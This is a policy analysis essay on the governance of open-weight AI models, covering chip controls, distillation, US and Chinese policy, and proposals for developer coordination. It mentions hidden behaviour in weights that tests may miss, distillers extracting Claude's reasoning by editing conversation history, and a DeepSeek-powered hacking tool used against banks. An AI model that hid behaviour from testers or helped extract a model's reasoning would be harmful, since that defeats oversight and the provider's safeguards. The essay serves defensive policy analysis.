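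The Senate's clause names ten companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu, and covers models "substantially derived" from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. A coding agent that Cursor fine-tuned from a Kimi model would probably fall under it. Thinking Machines' Inkling is a harder case, because Kimi K2.5 generated only some of its early training data. An inspector couldn't easily settle such cases from the weights alone, so the rule would depend heavily on honest records.

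The chairmen of the two House committees began their investigation in April and questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. They compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that AI models could be harder to remove, because people can rename them and build them into other products.

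Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts twelve recommendations from the chairmen. They want the government to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to test Chinese models systematically. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that a hospital or power company would know what it was running. Even without a ban, the list would help operators find and replace faulty models.

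The comparison with Huawei is limited because telecoms equipment may depend on its maker for repairs and updates, while an operator can run downloaded weights on a computer with no connection to China. The remaining danger is a fault or hidden behaviour in the weights, and the chairmen warn that ordinary tests may not detect hidden behaviour. If they are right, it is reasonable to restrict the most sensitive uses, but the concern applies to weights from any developer.

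A purchasing ban can protect the government from an unreliable supplier, but it does little to stop criminals from using the supplier's models. The chairmen cite attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacks make misuse of such models a more immediate concern, but a rule for American contractors wouldn't have stopped the attacker.

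### Chips

Chip controls slow the development of future models, including closed and military systems as well as open-weight ones, but have no effect on weights that are already published. The US has changed its policy several times. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited exports of both chips and the weights of powerful models, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that it exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

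In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that the US would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Other decisions tightened controls. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department said it would require licences for the most advanced chips even for shipments to Chinese companies' offices in other countries, such as Malaysia. Chinese firms may have received such chips abroad for almost a year before that. The rule of 19 November then extended the controls to large-scale Chinese use of chips abroad.

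Congress may go further by limiting exports of chips and chipmaking machines. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), summarising Bloomberg, reported on 8 December that the House's annual defence bill now included three bills that would do this. The bills had support from both parties, and Congress was on track to pass them within days.

The best evidence that the controls work is Moonshot's own expectation, reported by The Business Times, that without its overseas computing it would release major models at most half as often. Because the lag grows between releases, this would give defenders more time. If closed models improve steadily:

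**Average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases**

If Moonshot were the only developer and each of its models arrived about three months behind, as K3 did, the average lag would be six months with two releases a year and nine months with one. Other developers would fill some of the gaps, so the increase in lag would be smaller. But the lag at release might grow, because Moonshot would have fewer chips for experiments.

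So far the controls have slowed Chinese developers but not stopped them. K3 ranked third in the world nearly four years after the controls began, and Meituan says it has trained a large model on Chinese chips. The controls may also encourage open release, because a developer short of chips can publish its weights and let other companies run the model on theirs. A government that wants fewer dangerous weights made public should consider this side effect.

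### Distillation

The US has threatened more action against distillation than it has taken. After the White House accused Moonshot of distillation on 22 July, officials said Chinese AI companies could face investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions. China's Commerce Ministry called this "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures (AsiaOne, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, 2026). In September, the NSA and other agencies published a warning about distillation. The ministry repeated its threat and called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The US hadn't imposed any sanctions by mid-October, so nobody knows whether they would work.

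A law against distillation would have to distinguish copying from ordinary development. Developers routinely distil their own models, and many open licences allow others to do the same. Neither the open letter nor Amodei would restrict these uses. The clearest targets are fake accounts, hidden resale of access and breaches of a provider's terms, which a regulator can identify without deciding how much one model learned from another.

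Companies can also protect themselves, and Zhou describes the defences that Anthropic had introduced by October. Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a method distillers had used to extract Claude's reasoning, and prevented its older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. A new system for detecting bulk copying wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases. Anthropic also closed tens of thousands of accounts and now charges for some malicious requests even when they return nothing useful.

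Anthropic says these steps cut the amount of reasoning that people could extract by 90% to 99%. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. A 90% cut to MiniMax's collection would leave 10 billion tokens, probably still plenty, while a 99% cut would leave only 1 billion. This comparison is rough because only some of MiniMax's tokens would have been reasoning. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is a sign from outside Anthropic that better defences may be working.

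The defences cost Anthropic some sales and inconvenience some honest customers. They work less well if distillers can go elsewhere, so Anthropic has asked other American providers and cloud companies to adopt similar ones. Sacks suggested that companies' own defences could reduce the need for the government to act. No defence can prevent distillation from a model whose weights are already public.

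### Paying for an alternative

American companies use Chinese models mainly because they are good and cheap. The House chairmen concluded that the US had no open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance, and made building one a priority. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on Artificial Analysis's index when it was released in June, compared with 53.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

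Several proposals aim to close that gap. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants safer American open-weight models to be a national priority and warns that the US will otherwise leave the field to China. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. California's SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

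Public money could make a real difference at this scale. The $5 billion that Congress provided for replacing Chinese telecoms equipment would pay for the computing needed to train one near-frontier model a year for at least twelve years, using the high estimate of $400 million a year. But chips and money don't guarantee a model that people want to use, and several rich American companies have had both without producing one.

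Private companies are already trying to develop open-weight models. Reflection, which had published nothing by the summer, released its first, Beam, in early October. Beam has 501 billion weights, 23 billion of them active. Zhou reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection and was discussing closer involvement. Amazon followed with Ergo in December, but it trailed the best closed models by much more than K3.1 Pro did.

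An American model would reduce dependence on Chinese companies, but criminals could download it as easily as a Chinese one. If it were better at something dangerous than every existing open-weight model, it would also raise the baseline for the next release. A government that pays for a model can address these risks without passing a law. As a condition of the grant, it can require hostile fine-tuning tests and an independent review, and have the developer wait for the results before publishing.

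### China's support for openness and control

China's government has more direct influence over near-frontier open releases than any other government, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest models. So far it has encouraged these releases. The House chairmen cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning that foreign users would find it hard to leave.

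Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating Xi Jinping's praise for openness in a July speech as a final decision. The first of the four views on AI that Xi set out included openness, but the second called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and he ended by asking for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 plan, written before modern language models existed. Under a Chinese regulation on generative AI, the state is to give equal emphasis to development and security. The regulation in practice covers services offered to the public in mainland China and contains little about weights that foreigners download.

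Webster argues that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or otherwise, so officials evidently found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 acceptable. The benefits were large, because open models brought Chinese technology into workplaces around the world, attracted investors and staff to start-ups, and put pressure on American companies' prices while the US was restricting China's access to chips.

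Webster thinks China is unlikely to crack down on open models because dissidents could use them against the Communist Party, although some observers expect it to. Chinese internet users have to prove their identity, and the state watches the main platforms closely. The most capable models also need expensive hardware, and their developers train them to follow some political limits. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason for restrictions. When he wrote in August, American and British tests had found K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking. K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5, so Chinese officials now have more reason to worry about what their own companies publish.

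Beijing might also restrict releases for commercial or strategic reasons. The House chairmen mention reports that it has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits would reduce the number of near-frontier open releases, though the models might remain freely available inside China. Foreign companies could keep using weights they had already downloaded, but those that relied on Chinese hosted services could suddenly lose access.

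## Proposals for agreement among developers and states

As of December 2026, no known agreement among developers or governments limits the open release of AI models. The US can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, and a developer that decides alone to withhold its weights may lose users to a rival. Researchers, company leaders and officials have suggested several kinds of joint action, each of which would help with part of the coordination problem.

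| Proposal | What it would help with | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ceiling on dangerous abilities | Optimistic developers and a rising baseline | Developers that don't join |
| Minimum lag behind closed models | Pressure from rivals, and time for defenders | A baseline that still rises, only later |
| Common tests | Honest disagreement about a model | Commercial reasons to publish anyway |
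| Advance notice to defenders | Some of the harm to outsiders | The decision to publish |
| Promises that depend on rivals | Fear of holding back alone | Developers that want to publish whatever others do |
| Jointly funded models | Duplicate spending | Harm from the joint model |
| Liability or insurance | Harm that developers can ignore | Benefits that developers can't collect |
| Testing that includes China | Differing judgements across borders | What to do when a model fails |

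### A ceiling or a waiting period

Under a shared ceiling, developers would agree not to publish any model above a set level of dangerous ability. Petropoulos and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on common thresholds, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They note that OpenAI tested gpt-oss after hostile fine-tuning before releasing it, and that within weeks of the release DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

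A fixed ceiling on the danger of openly released models doesn't rise when someone publishes a stronger model, so small increases in danger can't add up to a large one. But members would have to agree on how much danger is acceptable. They would also need a way to raise the ceiling as defences improve, and members with a popular model awaiting release would want to raise it.

A minimum lag avoids that argument. Members would wait a set time, say nine months, after a closed model first reached the same level before releasing an open model. The idea seems to have no prominent sponsor, although DeepSeek's policy is similar in that it applies the strictest checks to models at or above the closed frontier. A waiting period guarantees defenders time, but a model that is too dangerous to publish at the start may still be too dangerous when the period ends.

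Members would also need to choose a test to measure the lag. GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by 3.4 to almost 7 months, depending on the test, so a five-month rule could have allowed or blocked it. The rule would also give closed developers some control over their competitors' release dates. If OpenAI or Anthropic kept a new model private for two extra months, open-weight developers would have to wait two months longer.

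### When a sixth developer refuses

Suppose six developers each publish a model every six months, on evenly staggered dates, and each model arrives three months behind the closed frontier. One of them publishes each month, so the best open-weight model is always three to four months behind. Five of the developers then agree to a minimum lag of nine months, and the sixth refuses.

| Situation | Shortest lag | Average lag |
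|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 3 months | 3.5 months |
| Five agree, and the sixth is as capable as they are | 3 months | 6 months |
| Five agree, and the sixth needs 7 months to catch up | 7 months | About 9 months |
| All six agree | 9 months | 9.5 months |

If the sixth developer is as capable as the others, the agreement doesn't lengthen the shortest preparation window. The average lag still rises to six months, because the sixth developer publishes only twice a year and closed models pull ahead between its releases. If the sixth developer is weaker, defenders gain much more time to prepare.

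The agreement weakens quickly when members leave. As long as at least one equally capable developer stays outside:

**Average lag in months = 3 + 3 ÷ number of developers outside**

The average lag is 6 months with one developer outside the agreement, 4.5 months with two, and 4 months with three. The first member to leave therefore eliminates 1.5 of the 2.5 months that the agreement had added.

This can cause the agreement to collapse. Suppose each member accepts losing some users if its own restraint adds at least a month to the average lag. With one outsider, each member's restraint adds 1.5 months, so all five stay. If one leaves anyway, perhaps because it is short of money, each remaining member's restraint adds only half a month, and the others leave too.

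Members could reduce this pressure by allowing each other to match any model that an outsider has already published. Once the outsider's model is public, withholding an equivalent one protects few people, and matching it could win back users without shortening the lag. Members would still be following the outsider's judgement about what is safe to release, and the outsider would control how fast the baseline rises.

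### Common tests and warnings to defenders

Developers could agree on a set of tests, including hostile fine-tuning, and accept each other's results or those of a shared tester. A company that built on a Kimi model, for example, would need to repeat only the tests whose results its own training could have affected. In September, OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). The July open letter supporting open weights also called for public funding for shared evaluation frameworks, AI News reported.

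Pooling results would help most against the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example, five well-meaning developers with independent errors had a 58% chance of a harmful release. If they averaged their estimates and all acted on the average, most of the errors would cancel out and the chance would fall to about 1%. If half the variance in their errors were shared, averaging would reduce the chance from 41% to about 10%. But a developer that expects to profit from a release might accept the pooled result and publish anyway.

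Developers could also warn defenders before they publish a model's weights. According to Fortune, the US government's voluntary testing framework lets a developer hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, though it exempts open-weight models. Thirty days would be more than twice as long as Moonshot and Z.ai waited between hosting their recent models and publishing the weights, but less than half of the 66 days that defenders might need.

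Nvidia and other American technology companies have launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build tools for defenders. At its launch it had no Chinese members and did not include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. It therefore lacked most of the developers whose models defenders would need to see early.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that won't hold back alone might promise to hold back if its rivals promise the same. thezvi describes slowing AI development in general as a stag hunt, or assurance game. Open release may have the same structure.

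In the earlier payoff table, developer A got its worst score, 2, when it alone held back. A conditional promise removes much of that risk, because A can still release and score 4 if B refuses to sign. Signing can therefore help A, and it leaves A no worse off if B declines.

A developer could sign an agreement to delay release and then publish its model early, so the agreement needs a penalty larger than the gain from breaking it. Each developer could deposit money with a third party and lose it by publishing early. Another developer could also retaliate by publishing its own model, but that wouldn't recall the weights already released.

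If a promise takes effect only when all fifteen capable developers sign, any one of them can block it by refusing. It would be better to require signatures only from the few developers whose open-weight models lead in a particular dangerous ability.

### Sharing the cost of a model

A developer that spends $80 million a year on computing can afford about one modest near-frontier model a year. Five such developers could pool their budgets to pay for one model at the high estimate of $400 million. They would also make one release decision instead of five, which would weaken the unilateralist's curse.

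The open letter calls for part of this, shared training datasets. Petropoulos and colleagues' institute, the Centre for Future Generations, works on a more ambitious idea, a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. In the US, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met several companies in July to discuss how American open-weight models could match Chinese ones, according to a post that thezvi quotes. Two months later, Hedlin complained that surprisingly little attention had gone to what the government should do about open-weight models.

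Joint funding saves money only if the partners stop training similar models themselves. Companies that compete on the quality of their models have little reason to stop, so the most likely partners are governments, universities, and companies that sell chips or cloud services.

### Liability and insurance

Liability would make developers pay for more of the harm their releases cause. The follower in the earlier example published a harmful model because it bore only 5% of the harm. If it had to bear more than 20%, it would keep the model closed.

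Making developers liable for all the harm from a release would go too far, because it would deter some releases that do more good than harm. Suppose a release brings the developer 20, benefits others by 100 and causes 50 of harm. Society gains 70 overall, but a developer that paid for all the harm would lose 30 and wouldn't release the model. A court could instead hold developers liable only if they skipped agreed tests or ignored the results. This would encourage care without penalizing developers every time someone misuses a model.

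Governments could also require developers to buy insurance before publishing a model. If an insurer put the chance of $1 billion in damage at 1%, the premium would be at least $10 million, more than half the estimated cost of pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A developer with good test results could pay less. But insurers have little data for setting such prices, and a pandemic would cost more than any of them could pay.

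If developers were liable for harm caused by their open models, courts would struggle to link an attack to a particular private copy, or to collect damages from a company in Beijing. Liability also wouldn't end the race to release first, because a developer that paid for all the harm it caused might still want to publish a week before its rival to attract users. A minimum testing standard would limit how much testing a developer could skip to release sooner.

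### Testing that includes China

Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests depends on China taking part, and the idea has some support in China's press. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026) that the US and China should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because incident alerts work only after something has gone wrong.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

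The two governments could agree on tests and each run them on its own country's models, so that neither would have to give its rival an unreleased model that is good at hacking. Alternatively, each could examine the other's models through a hosted service, as American and British agencies did with K3, but hosted access limits the tests they can run.

Shared methods would help settle disagreements like the one between Z.ai and CAISI over GLM-5.2. But they wouldn't oblige anyone to withhold a model unless the governments also agreed on which results block a release and who enforces the decision. China could probably enforce it more easily than the US, where no federal law gives officials a general power to stop publication.

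### What outsiders can check

Unlike most arms control agreements, rules on open release can't be broken in secret, because publishing weights is a public act. Anyone with enough hardware can test the weights, including after hostile fine-tuning. But by the time outsiders have done this, nobody can undo the release. Outsiders also can't tell from the files how a developer filtered its training data or whether it distilled a rival's model.

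Checking an unreleased model is much harder. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer tested the model it plans to publish or a weaker version, how hard the testers tried, or whether they left out bad results. A tester could address the first problem by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. After release, anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that the developer had published the model it tested.

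An independent examiner needs full access before release in order to judge the quality of the tests. Neil Chowdhury, whom thezvi cites, suggests letting researchers study a model's internal workings without putting the weights online. The weights might still leak, but far fewer people could copy them.

Limits on training would need far more inspection than a rule about publication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would cap training compute. Its inspectors would track AI chips and check how they are used. The cap could prevent dangerous closed models as well as open ones. A publication rule is easier to negotiate because it doesn't require access to data centres, but a government could follow it and still build a dangerous model in secret.

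### Competition law

American antitrust law makes some of these agreements risky. When competitors plainly agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without studying its effects. They judge many other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint testing standard would probably fall under the rule of reason. An agreement to delay the release of free models that compete with the members' paid products would be much harder to defend.

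A safety motive may not protect an agreement among developers from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason agencies arguably can't offset harm to competition with other kinds of benefit.

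Companies already face antitrust problems over plans to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit claiming that the four companies' coordination may have harmed paying subscribers. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's hostile response. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

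Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a narrower bill in July. Mills says it would exempt AI companies that share information about threats. The exemption might therefore cover warnings to defenders, but probably not a minimum lag.

Developers may not need an antitrust exemption for the more modest proposals. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Developers could, for example, ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which would tell them whether the department intended to challenge their plan. Legislation would be a safer way to set a waiting period than a private agreement, because companies would be obeying a public rule.

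### What cooperation exists

Companies and governments have made several joint statements on AI safety, but the few that mention open release set no limit on it.

| Arrangement | Participants | Main content | What it means for open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies | Thresholds for severe risks, and plans for models that cross them | No specific rule |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Testing, transparency and security | Calls for suitable safety measures |
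| APEC statement, July 2026 | 21 economies, including the US and China | Support for open-source AI | Asks for "strong security assurance" |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments | Talks about risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | No known rule |

Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul Commitments at the summit. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) finds that the Chinese commitments, which DeepSeek signed, closely resemble the Seoul text and sometimes share its wording. They put more emphasis on open source and, unlike the Seoul text, don't centre on red lines. The Chinese commitments include a line about open release and the Seoul text has thresholds, but neither ties open release to a threshold.

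The Chinese text may still matter, because the industry alliance behind it also produced a pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later shaped Chinese rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. In September 2025, Chinese standards bodies published a more detailed framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. The framework warns that published models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but its only specific remedy is to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread from one model to another. It isn't binding, although China often turns such guidance into technical standards quickly.

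The APEC statement is the clearest joint position on open models that includes both the US and China. According to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026), it calls for respect for data protection and intellectual property. Both governments could easily sign it because it supports open release and asks for assurance without defining it.

Talks between the US and China have focused on emergencies. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House didn't define an incident. By mid-November, neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A warning about a published model could still help defenders prepare.

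Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the two agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, which he considered a major achievement of the trip. In the same interview, he called the US lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the leaders remained far apart on wider rules. A treaty on open release therefore looks unlikely soon, but the two countries could still exchange testing methods.

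### The case against coordinating

Critics fear that established companies would use safety agreements to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. According to the open letter, as published by Microsoft (2026), open weights create rivalry in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models. Fortune reports that smaller developers also worry that customers will treat closed models as "government-approved" if only the largest companies help design the tests.

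Their worry has some basis in history. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts points to "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Coordination is also easier among a few companies than among fifteen, so a government that relied on it might start to favor a more concentrated industry.

thezvi replies that people make this accusation even when a proposal would slow only the companies in front. That is a good defence of limits on frontier training, but it doesn't work for a minimum lag on open release, which would mainly burden followers such as Moonshot and Z.ai. They could still sell hosted access during the wait, so some pressure on prices would remain. But Moonshot ran out of computing capacity within days of launching K3, and customers that need to run a model privately would have to use an older one.

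Common tests carry less risk of entrenchment than a waiting period, particularly if a public body runs the tests, publishes the criteria and applies them to closed models too. An agreement to withhold weights needs stronger evidence of a specific danger. Members could also give it an expiry date, so that they would have to justify it again to renew it.
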